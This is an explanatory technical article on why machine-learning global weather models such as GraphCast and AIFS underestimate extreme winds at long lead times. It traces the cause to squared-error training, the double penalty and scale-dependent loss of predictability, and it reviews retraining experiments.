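# Why data-driven global weather models weaken extreme winds at long lead times, and what has been tried to fix it

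## How data-driven models forecast wind, and what smoothing means

Data-driven weather models learn from past weather data how the atmosphere changes, instead of solving physical equations. Many of them put storms in about the right place but make them too weak. Hurricane Ian was the most intense Atlantic hurricane of 2022. GraphCast, a data-driven model from Google DeepMind, predicted Ian's position near the Florida coast five days ahead to within about 125 km. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) showed that the storm in that forecast was unrealistically weak.

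*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 studies and found that data-driven models mostly do better than physics-based ones at forecasting the tracks of tropical cyclones and the location of large weather systems. The evidence tends to favor physics-based models for the intensity of extreme events.

### Two ways to compute a forecast

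A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations of air motion and heat for each box in short time steps. It uses approximate formulas for processes smaller than a box, such as much of what happens inside clouds. The model starts from the analysis, a best estimate of the present atmosphere that a weather centre makes by combining recent observations with an earlier short forecast.

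Data-driven models are usually compared with HRES, the high-resolution single forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its grid spacing is about 9 km, and a ten-day forecast takes around an hour on a supercomputer. Most research still uses the name HRES, although ECMWF dropped it with a 2026 upgrade and now issues the same forecast as the "ENS control".

A data-driven model is a neural network, which is a very large formula with adjustable numbers (36.7 million of them in GraphCast). Training adjusts those numbers until the output resembles the weather that came next. The training data usually come from ERA5, ECMWF's hourly reconstruction of the weather since 1940. ECMWF made ERA5 by running a fixed 2016 version of its physics-based model and correcting it with observations in twelve-hour windows. So even a purely data-driven model learns from a physics-based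 model's estimate of the atmosphere, on a quarter-degree grid (about 28 km at the equator).

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that takes in two states of the global atmosphere, the present one and the one six hours earlier. Each state holds 227 numbers at each of 1,038,240 grid points. The network computes how much every number will change over the next six hours and adds that change to the present state. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds the new state back in as input and repeats the step. This process is called the rollout, and a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. From the third step on, both input states are the model's own output.

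During training, a loss function measures the mismatch between the forecast and ERA5 as a single number, which the training algorithm tries to reduce. GraphCast's loss function is the squared difference between forecast and truth, as a weighted average over grid points and variables. It favours smooth forecasts whenever the outcome is uncertain. Lam and colleagues first trained the model with 300,000 updates on single six-hour steps, then with 11,000 updates on rollouts that grew from 2 steps to 12, so that the loss eventually covered three days. GraphCast was therefore never trained on forecasts longer than three days. On test data from 2018, it still had lower average errors than HRES on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made).

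Four other models come up repeatedly in studies of storm winds. Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, describe their main differences:

- Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, consists of separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so a long forecast can get by with fewer steps.
- FuXi, from Fudan University, hands the forecast from one network to the next, with versions tuned for days 0–5, 5–10 and 10–15.
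- Aurora, from Microsoft, learned from other reanalyses, operational forecasts and climate simulations as well as ERA5.
- AIFS, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, is ECMWF's own model and comes in a single-forecast and an ensemble version.

The single-forecast version, AIFS Single, became operational on 25 February 2025. According to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), its developers trained it on squared error, as Lam and colleagues did with GraphCast. On 12 May 2026 ECMWF introduced second versions of both AIFS models. According to its release notes, ECMWF stopped its experimental runs of Aurora, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather as part of the same change, so much of the published evidence on weak winds concerns models that it no longer runs.

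### One forecast, many forecasts, and their average

GraphCast and AIFS Single give one forecast for each starting state. An ensemble gives many, and the differences between them show how uncertain the forecast is. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has 50 members with slightly altered starting states and physics, plus an unaltered control forecast. The ensemble version of AIFS, in operation since 1 July 2025, also produces 51 forecasts (ECMWF, 2025).

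Averaging the members of an ensemble weakens extreme winds when the members place a storm in different locations. Suppose each of five members has a storm core with winds of 40 m/s in a different place, and winds of 10 m/s everywhere else. Every member shows a dangerous storm, but the average wind at each of the five core locations is only 16 m/s, too weak to be a storm.

*WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a public benchmark for global forecasts, compares forecasts of Hurricane Laura in 2020. The average of ECMWF's ensemble missed the storm's strength and location because it blended several possible tracks. HRES, a single physics-based run, predicted the track and landfall almost perfectly up to five days ahead. Over the whole of 2020, however, the ensemble average had lower errors than HRES at all but the shortest lead times, and for wind its errors were lower after only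 about twelve hours. A forecast can therefore have a low average error without containing a realistic storm. The smooth output of a data-driven model is formally a single forecast, but in this respect it is more like an ensemble average than an ensemble member.

### What counts as wind

The models forecast wind as two components, west–east (u) and south–north (v), at 10 metres above the ground and at a series of pressure levels higher up (37 in GraphCast). Users compute wind speed from these components as √(u² + v²). In GraphCast's loss function, the two 10-metre components have a combined weight of 0.2 out of a total of 7.4, compared with 1.0 for temperature at 2 metres, so surface wind is only a small direct part of the training objective.

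A forecast can be right on average for both wind components, u and v, and still underestimate wind speed. Suppose a 20 m/s wind is equally likely to blow from the west or from the south. Averaging the two cases gives 10 m/s in each component, but a wind with those components has a speed of only 14 m/s. Rasp and colleagues found that GraphCast's wind speeds became increasingly too low with lead time, although neither component was biased on its own. They attribute this to training that treats each component separately and can miss how the two vary together. Pangu-Weather did not have this bias in the same evaluation, so forecasting u and v does not necessarily cause it.

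"Wind" in a storm report may also mean several things. A model's 10-metre wind represents a whole grid box at one moment. A gust is the peak over a few seconds at one spot, and it is often what brings down trees and roofs. Meteorologists rate tropical cyclones by maximum sustained wind, which is the highest wind anywhere in the storm at 10 metres, averaged over one minute in American practice and over ten minutes at many other agencies. The wind for a grid box nearly 30 km wide will usually be lower than that maximum, even when the forecast is as good as the grid allows. Subich and colleagues found that tropical cyclones in HRES data were already weaker than observed before any forecast began.

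Gusts are even harder to compare because AIFS does not output them, as Karmouche, Hewson and Magnusson (2026) point out in *Severe storms in the age of machine learning*. The model works on a grid of about 32 km and gives results every six hours, so a short-lived peak can also fall between two output times. ERA5, which is used as training data, also tends to underestimate winds near the surface.

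### Measuring smoothness scale by scale

Smoothing is the loss of peaks, sharp gradients and small-scale variation in a forecast field. To measure it, meteorologists split the field into waves of different lengths. The wavenumber k is the number of waves that fit around the Earth, so the wavelength is roughly 40,000 km divided by k.

In an invented example, the wind along a line varies as the sum of a broad wave, 4,000 km long with an amplitude of 10 m/s (k = 10), and a short wave, 400 km long with an amplitude of 4 m/s (k = 100).

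The power spectrum lists how much variation a field contains at each wavenumber. Subich and colleagues write it as

$$P_k(x)=\sum_l |\alpha_x(k,l)|^2$$

where x is the field, α is the strength of each wave pattern in it, and l runs over all the patterns that share the wavenumber k. Power goes with the square of amplitude, so in the example the broad wave and the short wave have power in the proportion 100 to 16.

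The amplitude ratio compares the forecast x with the truth y at one scale:

$$A_k=\sqrt{P_k(x)/P_k(y)}$$

If the forecast gives the short wave an amplitude of 2 m/s instead of 4 m/s, the amplitude ratio at k = 100 is 0.5, and the forecast has lost three quarters of the power at that scale.

Coherence is the correlation between forecast and truth at one scale:

$$C_k=\frac{\sum_l \mathrm{Re}\,[\alpha_x(k,l)\,\alpha_y^*(k,l)]}{\sqrt{P_k(x)\,P_k(y)}}$$

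Halving the short wave's amplitude leaves its coherence at 1, because the crests are still in the right places. Shifting the full-strength wave by 100 km, a quarter of its length, leaves the amplitude ratio at 1 but reduces the coherence to 0. The same shift only reduces the coherence of a 4,000 km wave to 0.99. A position error that is trivial for a large pressure system can therefore ruin the forecast of a narrow band of wind.

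Effective resolution is the smallest scale at which a model still shows realistic variation, and it is usually much coarser than the grid. Similarly, a photograph slightly out of focus has as many pixels as a sharp one but lacks the fine detail. This matters for storms because fronts and tropical cyclones have structures only 50–80 km across, according to *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026). Those structures are wider than the 28 km grid spacing but far smaller than the scales at which many models begin to lose variation.

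How far below depends on how the limit is defined. Subich and colleagues set it where the forecast has lost 25% of the power, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary, and got about 1,250 km for GraphCast's five-day forecasts, averaged over all its variables. Massimo Bonavita, in *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023), set it where the spectrum visibly departs from ERA5 and got 500–700 km for Pangu-Weather. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) uses a 50% loss that persists over five consecutive wavenumbers, and applies it to winds at the 500 hPa level, about 5.5 km up. For the same smooth forecast, a 25% limit gives a coarser figure than a 50% limit, so we can't conclude from these figures that Pangu-Weather is twice as sharp as GraphCast.

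A forecast can also have a realistic spectrum and still be wrong, because the spectrum measures how much variation there is at each scale but not where it is. Random noise of the right strength at each scale would have the same spectrum. Rasp and colleagues therefore treat a realistic spectrum as necessary for realism but not sufficient.

### Low peaks, weak gradients and misplaced storms

A peak that is too low, a gradient that is too weak and a storm in the wrong place are different faults in a wind forecast, though it is easy to call them all "too smooth".

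Smoothing typically lowers peaks and weakens gradients together, but by different amounts. In the invented wind field, halving the short wave lowers the highest wind from 14 to 12 m/s, a loss of 14%. The steepest change in wind along the line drops by about 40%, because the short wave supplies most of the slope but only a small part of the peak wind speed. Fronts should therefore degrade before peaks do, and a forecast with an acceptable maximum wind speed may still spread the wind over far too wide an area.

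Karmouche and colleagues found that AIFS Single reproduced the tracks and broad frontal layout of storms Amy and Éowyn, which struck north-western Europe in 2025, but made the gradients too smooth and the peak winds too weak. As Éowyn crossed Ireland, the forecast central pressure was only about 4 hPa too high, but the forecast winds near the centre weakened while the real ones did not. A nearly correct central pressure is therefore a poor guide to whether the forecast winds are right. Hewitt, Volonté and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the forecast skill of machine-learning weather prediction models*, also report smoothed frontal gradients in two British windstorms.

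Pattern displacement is a different error, in which the forecast storm has a realistic shape and strength but is in the wrong place or arrives at the wrong time. Squared error penalizes such a forecast twice, once where it put the storm and once where the storm really was, which meteorologists call the double penalty. A forecaster may still prefer it. For storm Poly, which hit the Netherlands in July 2023, *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) compares a physics-based forecast with one from Bris, a data-driven model with a finer grid over part of the globe. The physics-based forecast showed the band of winds above 25 m/s that affected Amsterdam, slightly displaced and slightly too weak. In the Bris forecast, those winds were at least 10 m/s weaker. This is only one storm, but the displaced band would have been more useful to anyone deciding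 whether to issue a warning.

Researchers track each storm and score errors in its position and strength separately. Dacre and colleagues measure position as the distance between the forecast and analysed storm centres, and strength as the highest 10-metre wind anywhere within 6 degrees (some 670 km) of each centre. A storm with the right winds in the wrong place therefore has a position error but no wind error. *DaYu-TC* (2026) also scores these errors separately for tropical cyclones, measuring position, maximum wind and central pressure against the US record of observed storms. However, a forecast can score perfectly on position and strength even if it puts the strongest winds on the wrong side of the storm.

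## What squared-error training rewards when the outcome is uncertain

A squared-error loss compares forecast and truth at each grid point, so it does not score a storm's position and strength separately. This is a problem because the starting data leave several outcomes possible five days later, and the model has to give one number for each grid point. If the starting data fully determined the weather, the best forecast would match the truth, and the loss would be harmless.

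### The best single number is an average

Let Y be the wind at one grid point at a fixed lead time, and let μ be its conditional mean, which is the average of all the outcomes still possible given the starting data. The expected squared error of any forecast f is

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-f)^2]=\mathrm{Var}(Y)+(\mu-f)^2$$

The first term is the variance of the outcomes, which the forecast cannot change. The second term is zero only when f equals μ, so the conditional mean has the lowest expected squared error. This is true whatever the shape of the distribution or the design of the network. It is also true for each variable at each grid point separately, so the weights in the loss function do not change which forecast is best. GraphCast's small weight on surface wind may affect how close the network gets to the conditional mean, but a larger weight would only bring it closer to that same smooth mean.

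The network learns this average during training, without anyone computing it. ERA5 contains many starting states that are nearly alike but lead to different weather. The network gives nearly the same output for all of them, and the output with the lowest total squared error is the average of the weather that followed.

Absolute error, the size of the difference without squaring, is lowest on average when the forecast is the median rather than the mean. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts both with a single physics-based forecast, which is one possible version of the future weather. That forecast can be badly wrong, but it does not average over possible outcomes.

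### A storm in one of four places

Suppose a storm will bring winds of 30 m/s to one of four neighbouring grid cells, each equally likely, while the other three have 10 m/s. The table gives the expected error of three forecasts, added up over the four cells.

| Forecast | Squared error (m²/s²) | Absolute error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s in one guessed cell, 10 m/s in the others | 600 | 30 |
| 15 m/s everywhere | 300 | 30 |
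| 10 m/s everywhere | 400 | 20 |

The sharp forecast puts the storm in the right cell one time in four and then has no error. Otherwise it is 20 m/s too low where the storm is and 20 m/s too high where it put the storm. Each error contributes 400 when squared, so this double penalty totals 800, and the average over all four cases is 600. The flat forecast is always 15 m/s too low in one cell (225) and 5 m/s too high in the other three (75 in total), which makes 300. A forecast with no storm scores 400, which is also better than the sharp forecast's average, although only the sharp forecast can be exactly right.

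Switching to absolute error does not solve the problem, because the forecast that minimizes it is the median. Every cell has a 75% chance of 10 m/s, so the median is 10 m/s everywhere and the storm disappears from the forecast. If one cell had a 60% chance of the storm, the median there would be 30 m/s, compared with a mean of 22 m/s. Training on absolute error therefore keeps features whose position is fairly certain and removes the rest. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) lists Pangu-Weather among the models trained on absolute error.

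When a storm's position is uncertain, averaging the possible wind fields tends to weaken the peak. The highest value in the average field can never exceed the average of the highest values in the individual fields, and it is usually lower. Uncertain timing has the same effect, since a storm that may arrive six hours late may be in a different place at the forecast time. If the grid cell were known and the wind there were equally likely to reach 25 or 35 m/s, the mean forecast would be 30 m/s, with no systematic weakness.

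The weakening grows as the range of possible positions widens. With N equally likely cells, the mean in each is 10 + 20/N m/s, which is 20 m/s for two cells, 15 m/s for four and 12 m/s for ten. This is probably the simplest explanation of why extreme winds fade with lead time in a model trained for those lead times.

Meteorologists knew about the double penalty long before neural networks, and they designed scores to soften it. Neighbourhood scores, for example, compare the forecast and observed shares of grid points above a threshold within a window, so a small displacement lowers the score only slightly. These scores do not fully remove the incentive to smooth forecasts. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* (2026) found that two of them favour forecasts that are too uniform.

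### Leith's square root of two

In the four-cell example, the sharp guess has twice the squared error of the flat forecast, so its root-mean-square error (RMSE) is √2 times as large, or 41% larger. The same ratio appears whenever the sharp forecast is a random draw Y′ from the possible outcomes:

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-Y')^2]=2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

The truth and a sharp forecast both vary around the conditional mean, so the sharp forecast's expected squared error is the sum of the two variances. Forecasting the conditional mean itself leaves only the variance of the truth.

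Brenowitz and colleagues trace this result to Leith (1974), who found that running a model several times and averaging the results greatly improved the squared-error skill of wind forecasts, in the 6- to 10-day range in one case and the 2- to 5-day range in another. He attributed much of the gain to filtering, because averaging damps erroneous small-scale structure in favour of the more predictable large scales. Squared-error training has a similar effect on a neural network's forecasts.

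ECMWF's forecast user guide (2015) gives the same figure for lead times so long that nothing is predictable. The conditional mean is then the climatological average, and a forecast with realistic variability has an error 41% larger than a forecast of that average. The guide calls it a paradox that making a physics-based model more realistic might increase its errors.

HRES is therefore at a disadvantage when forecasts are scored by RMSE. It starts from the best available analysis, so it does better than a random draw in the first days, but the disadvantage approaches the full 41% at long lead times. Brenowitz and colleagues conclude that any clear advantage a single forecast has at long lead times must come from reduced variance.

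They also tested a way around the problem by treating nine forecasts that started 12 hours apart, all valid at the same moment, as an ensemble. In single forecasts for 2018, GraphCast beat both HRES and Pangu-Weather at 500 hPa height and 850 hPa temperature, by a margin that grew with lead time. When each model's nine forecasts were averaged first, the three models were nearly tied. Averaging smooths every model's forecasts, so a model whose forecasts are already smooth gains less from it.

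### Wind has a direction to lose

So far the wind has been a single number. Averaging its two components across possible directions loses speed even when the speed is certain, as in the earlier example of a wind from the west or the south. If the wind is sure to reach 30 m/s and those two directions are equally likely, the best forecast under squared error is 21 m/s, which is 29% too weak. For any two equally likely directions an angle θ apart, the forecast keeps a fraction cos(θ/2) of the speed. The loss is only 3% for directions 30° apart, but opposite directions cancel completely.

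Winds circle a cyclone's centre, so a nearby town could have winds from opposite directions depending on the storm's track. The wind is northerly if the storm passes on one side of the town and southerly if it passes on the other. Temperature and pressure don't cancel in this way when averaged. Wind speed wouldn't either if a network were trained to output it directly, since the mean speed in the example is 30 m/s. Uncertainty about the storm's position would still weaken the network's peak winds, though.

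### How much damping is best

The four-cell example is artificial, but there is a general formula for how much a model should weaken its forecasts. Subich and colleagues derive it for a single variable. Measure truth and forecast as departures from normal, and scale them so that the truth has a standard deviation of 1. If the forecast has a standard deviation σ and correlates with the truth at ρ, the expected squared error is

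$$\sigma^2+1-2\sigma\rho=(\sigma-\rho)^2+1-\rho^2$$

Squared error is lowest at σ = ρ, so a forecast that correlates with the truth at 0.6 should have 0.6 times the true standard deviation. Its squared error is then 0.64, compared with 0.80 if it had the full standard deviation. Shrinking the forecast this way cuts RMSE by about 11% without adding any information about the weather, because multiplying a forecast by a constant does not change its correlation with the truth.

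The effect on extremes is much larger than the effect on the typical forecast. If the values follow a normal distribution, the truth exceeds two standard deviations about 2.3% of the time. The optimally damped forecasts exceed the same threshold less often:

| Correlation with truth | Share of forecasts above the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 1.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.6% |
| 0.6 | 0.04% |

At a correlation of 0.6, an event that happens in 228 of 10,000 cases appears in only about 4 of 10,000 forecasts. These figures assume a normal distribution, which wind speeds do not follow, so they will differ in practice. The formula for the best σ does not depend on that assumption.

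The damped forecast is unbiased in the sense that when it gives one standard deviation above normal, the outcome averages one standard deviation above normal. But on days when the outcome is two standard deviations above normal, the damped forecast averages only 0.72 (ρ² times 2). A full-strength forecast with the same correlation would average 1.2, which is also too low. Some of the shortfall in a collection of severe storms therefore comes from choosing cases that turned out to be extreme, and separating that part from the effect of smoothing requires a comparison with a sharp model.

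In *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, Bonavita and Geer (2025) reach the same optimum with geometry. They draw a triangle with climatology, truth and forecast at its corners. The side from forecast to truth is the error, the side from climatology to forecast is the forecast anomaly, and the angle at climatology depends on the correlation. For a fixed angle, the error is smallest when it is perpendicular to the forecast anomaly. The true anomaly is then the hypotenuse, so the forecast anomaly must be smaller than the true one.

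In Bonavita and Geer's ten-day forecasts of 500 hPa height, the amplitude of ECMWF's ensemble average was close to the value that minimises error. Its anomaly correlation was above 0.7, compared with about 0.6 for the unperturbed forecast. Averaging sharp physics-based forecasts produced this damping without any training, which is good evidence that the damping comes from uncertainty and not from some peculiarity of neural networks.

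Bonavita and Geer also split the error into a part along the true anomaly (information error) and a part at right angles to it (noise error). Damping lowers the noise error but raises the information error. For 500 hPa height between March 2024 and February 2025, GraphCast was ahead of ECMWF's physics-based model by about 12 hours of lead time even on information error. For surface variables, including 10-metre wind, the physics-based model had comparable or lower information error, so much of GraphCast's lower RMSE there came from weaker variability. This doesn't establish which model's forecasts contain more information about surface wind, because if GraphCast's anomalies were too small, multiplying them by a constant above 1 would reduce its information error without adding any information.

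### Small scales fade first

A single correlation for the whole field hides the most important part, which is that predictability depends on scale. Subich and colleagues repeat the derivation for each wavenumber k. Squared error is convenient here because the errors at different scales simply add up. In terms of the true power P, the amplitude ratio A and the coherence C, it is

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\sum_k P_k(y)\left(A_k^2+1-2A_kC_k\right)$$

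Each term has the same form as before, so the minimum is at

$$A_k=C_k$$

Squared error is lowest when the ratio of forecast to actual amplitude at each scale equals the coherence at that scale. The forecast then keeps a share of the actual power equal to the coherence squared. Subich and colleagues later based a new loss function on this equation.

Subich and colleagues found that GraphCast's five-day forecasts have an effective resolution of 1,250 km, the scale at which they have lost 25% of the power. That loss corresponds to an amplitude ratio of 0.87. If the model were at the squared-error optimum, 1,250 km would also be the scale at which its coherence falls to 0.87. A finer grid would then not improve the effective resolution unless it also made the forecast more accurate.

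Why is coherence lower at small scales? Position errors explain a lot of it. Suppose a wave has the right shape and strength, but its position is uncertain, with normally distributed errors. Averaging over the possible positions leaves a fraction exp(−2π²s²/λ²) of the amplitude, where s is the standard deviation of the position and λ the wavelength:

| Wavelength | s = 50 km | s = 100 km | s = 200 km |
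|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 km | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 km | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 400 km | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

A position error of 50 km substantially weakens only the shortest wave. An error of 200 km eliminates that wave and reduces the amplitude of the 1,000 km wave by more than half. The fading therefore spreads from small scales to larger ones as the position error grows with lead time.

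Real storms also change shape and strength, but smaller features still become unpredictable before larger ones. According to ECMWF's *Forecast Error Growth*, current forecasts are typically good to around day 2 for fronts and small weather systems, day 4 for cyclones and day 8 for the long planetary waves. A conditional mean should therefore lose sharp fronts first, then the strength of cyclones, and keep the broad pattern around them much longer.

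Real models lose power in this order. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, ran ten data-driven models from 30 starting dates. In the models trained on squared error, power at 500 hPa typically fell below half the true value at wavelengths of about 500 km by day 5 and about 1,300 km by day 15. The squared-error model in *FastNet* (2025) loses power at all wavenumbers above about 10, and loses more at longer lead times.

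Subich and colleagues tracked a coarser, one-degree version of GraphCast during training, at wavelengths of about 400 km. The amplitude ratio and the coherence stayed close to each other throughout. The model smoothed this scale early on, then partly sharpened it as it learned to predict it. When training moved on to rollouts of up to three days, the longer forecasts became smoother. These results cover only temperature at 850 hPa and a single scale, but they confirm the formula fairly directly. They also show that networks learn to smooth a scale faster than they learn to predict it, so a model whose training stops early may be smoother than the atmosphere's unpredictability warrants.

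### One lead time is not a rollout

The derivations above apply to the lead times included in the training loss. GraphCast needs 40 steps to reach day 10 but was trained on at most 12, so we cannot directly derive from them what its ten-day forecast should look like.

Chaining 40 conditional means does not produce the ten-day conditional mean, as it would if the atmosphere were linear. In a nonlinear system, averaging first and then stepping forward gives a different answer from stepping forward and then averaging. For example, suppose a toy system squares its value at each step, and the value is now 1 or 3 with equal probability. The average is 2, which becomes 4 after one step, but the true outcomes are 1 and 9, with an average of 5.

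If the input fully determined the state six hours later, a perfect network would reproduce that state exactly. In a rollout, chaos would still amplify small errors in the starting data until the forecast storm was in the wrong place, but the storm would keep its strength, as it does in a physics-based model. Chaos alone therefore doesn't explain why storms fade. Each step may blur the forecast a little because the input leaves out small-scale detail, and the blur may accumulate. Multi-step training may also favor smoother forecasts, because they reduce the expected squared error several days ahead.

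Lost detail does accumulate in at least some models. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) reports that squared-error models forecasting clouds a few hours ahead lost more detail after three hours than after one, mainly at scales below 100 km. Multi-step training cannot be the reason, because the developers deliberately avoided it. But a spurious peak in the spectrum also grew over the same period, so the models were gaining noise at some scales while losing real detail at others.

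A rollout can even gain small-scale power overall. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) turned several single-forecast models into ensembles by randomly changing their trained weights. All of these ensembles gained small-scale power in 500 hPa height over 15 days, and those based on GraphCast and AIFS gained the most. The random changes may have caused some of that gain, so the result is only weak evidence about the unmodified models. It does show that repeatedly applying a network trained on squared error doesn't always produce a smooth field.

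### An attempt at a general theorem

Garg and colleagues turn the argument into a theorem about any model trained on squared error, whatever its design. At the optimum, they state, the forecast's expected power at each scale is at most the true power:

$$E_{\text{true}}(\ell)-E_{\text{forecast}}(\ell,\tau)=\mathrm{Var}_\ell(\tau)$$

Here ℓ is the wavenumber, τ the lead time, and Var the part of the variation that the starting state does not determine. The proof is correct and short. It combines two textbook results: the conditional mean minimises squared error, and the law of total variance splits variation into a predictable and an unpredictable part. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the basic idea is old. They mainly add the formulation by scale, which agrees with that of Subich and colleagues.

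The theorem implies that a larger or better-designed network trained on squared error can avoid the loss of power only by predicting the weather better. But it assumes that the network has reached the exact optimum at the lead time in question, which a long rollout does not guarantee.

The test on ten models is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for the equation. By day 5, the seven models that Garg and colleagues classify as squared-error models had lost power at small scales, despite very different designs. The three trained with other kinds of loss largely kept it. This is good evidence that the loss function matters, but the models also differ in training data, step length and rollout training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the loss function. Garg and colleagues did not measure the unpredictable variance separately, for instance with an ensemble, so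 they could not check whether it equals the missing power.

Some of their results don't match the conditional mean, the forecast that minimizes squared error. Pangu-Weather had too much power at the smallest scales, and FengWu, a model from Shanghai, had far too much by day 15, but a true conditional mean cannot have excess power on average. Pangu-Weather may not belong with the models trained on squared error, since Brenowitz and colleagues list its loss as absolute error. Garg and colleagues suspect that FengWu's rollout is unstable.

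Two of Garg and colleagues' supporting explanations also need correcting. They attribute the early loss of small scales to errors that grow faster at higher wavenumbers, but their own formula gives this only below roughly 500–1,000 km. At larger scales, the growth rate falls as wavenumber increases. They also write that omitting a feature is better than misplacing it once the position error exceeds about half a wavelength. Their formula for the error of a displaced wave is A²(1 − cos φ), where A is its amplitude and φ the displacement as an angle, while omitting the wave gives an error of A²/2. Omission therefore gives the smaller error when φ exceeds 60°, or one sixth of a wavelength. For a 500 km wave, that is about 80 km instead of 250 km, so squared error starts to favor smoothing much earlier than they suggest.

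The biggest difficulty is that the squared-error models differ so much from one another. If they were all near the five-day optimum for the same atmosphere, their spectra should be similar, apart from modest differences in accuracy. Garg and colleagues' index of spectral fidelity for 500 hPa wind implies that, at a typical scale, power on day 5 was off by a factor of about 2.5 for Aurora, 6 for GraphCast and 20 for FengWu. Differences that large probably come from multi-step training and from what happens to errors during the rollout.

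## Training experiments that isolate the causes

Retraining one model with a single change gives clearer evidence of what causes smoothing than comparing finished models, which differ from each other in too many ways. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments* (2026) compared four data-driven models on ten tornado events. Seven days ahead, all four tended to miss the highest values of a wind-shear measure that forecasters use to judge tornado risk, but the comparison could not isolate how much each model's loss function contributed.

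### Longer rollouts and the blurring filter

Lam and colleagues compared versions of GraphCast whose training had reached different rollout lengths, from 1 to 12 six-hour steps. Versions trained on shorter rollouts tended to be more accurate at short lead times and less accurate at long ones. To see how this related to smoothing, they fitted an "optimal blurring" filter to each version's forecasts.

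The filter splits a forecast field into waves and multiplies all waves of wavenumber k by the same number, b. Lam and colleagues chose the values of b that gave the lowest squared error on forecasts for 2017, separately for each variable, height and lead time, and then applied them to forecasts for 2018. In terms of the amplitude ratio A and the coherence C, the best choice is

$$b_k=\frac{C_k}{A_k}$$

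If a forecast has an amplitude ratio of 0.9 and a coherence of 0.6 at some scale, b is 0.67 and the filter reduces the amplitude ratio to 0.6. If the amplitude ratio equals the coherence, b is 1 and the filter changes nothing. The filter can therefore be used to test whether a model already smooths its forecasts by the amount that minimizes squared error.

Up to the lead time covered by its training, GraphCast's forecasts were generally already smooth enough to minimize squared error. A blurring filter reduced the error further only at longer lead times, so the version trained on three-day rollouts gained little from it before day 3. GraphCast's ten-day forecast, though smooth, is therefore still sharper than the ten-day conditional mean would be. Training the same model on ten-day rollouts would probably weaken its storms further.

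Even after filtering, the versions trained on more steps had lower errors at long lead times. Blurring therefore could not replace multi-step training, which must improve something besides the overall amount of smoothing. Lam and colleagues suggest that a user who wants the sharpest possible forecast could use a version trained on few steps, but would also lose some real accuracy.

However, their filter smooths every place equally, so it blurs the predictable detail along a coastline as much as the unpredictable detail in a moving front. A network can instead limit its blurring to places where the outcome is uncertain, so some of the advantage that remained after filtering may come from this more selective smoothing.

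### Lower error from less variety

Averaging forecasts is more selective than the filter, because it removes detail only where the forecasts disagree. Brenowitz and colleagues, for example, compared averages of lagged ensembles, each a set of nine forecasts with staggered start times. For a nominal lead time of five days, the nine forecasts started between three and seven days before the target time.

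Four of the nine forecasts in the lagged ensemble started later than the nominal start, so nobody could issue it in practice. It is useful as a test because it needs only an archive of past single forecasts and treats every model the same way, with no decisions about how to disturb the starting state. At five days, the scores of the lagged ensemble built from ECMWF's physics-based forecasts rose and fell from date to date much as those of ECMWF's real ensemble did.

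The method is informative because of a simple identity. For members x_m with average x̄, and truth y,

$$\overline{(x_m-y)^2}=(\bar{x}-y)^2+\overline{(x_m-\bar{x})^2}$$

where the long bars denote an average over the members. The typical squared error of a single forecast is the squared error of the ensemble average plus the spread of the members around it. Suppose the average is wrong by 2 K and the members scatter around it by 1.5 K. A typical single forecast is then wrong by 2.5 K. If the scatter falls to 0.9 K while the average stays as wrong as before, the single-forecast error drops to 2.2 K, although the forecasts together contain no better information.

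Brenowitz and colleagues trained SFNO, a data-driven model from NVIDIA, on single six-hour steps and then fine-tuned it on rollouts of 2, 3, 5, 9 and finally 11 steps, or nearly three days. With each extension, the error of single forecasts of 850 hPa temperature fell substantially. The error of the ensemble average improved much less, and so did the CRPS, a score that rewards an ensemble for both accuracy and realistic spread. The ensemble's spread fell sharply, and it dropped relative to the error of the average at every stage. In the physics-based lagged ensemble, spread and error stayed roughly equal.

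The later versions were also trained more in total, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of rollout length. But extra training alone should have improved the ensemble average too, and it doesn't readily explain why the spread collapsed. Brenowitz and colleagues give the simplest interpretation, which is that multi-step training acts much like averaging an ensemble.

After Lam and colleagues filtered both models' forecasts, GraphCast still beat HRES on 88% of their comparisons, down from 90%, whereas the lagged ensembles of the two models were nearly tied. These results are compatible because a count of wins ignores the size of each win, and the filter generally narrowed GraphCast's lead. Averaging nine forecasts also smooths HRES selectively, which a uniform filter cannot do. GraphCast's advantage over HRES is therefore probably real but smaller than the raw error scores suggest,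 at least for the two variables in the lagged test.

### Smoothing arrives with the multi-day stages

Subich and colleagues tracked a one-degree GraphCast through snapshots taken during training. Its amplitude ratio stayed close to its coherence, and its longer forecasts became smoother once training moved on to rollouts. The rollout phase made up less than 4% of the updates, so a model can learn this smoothing quickly.

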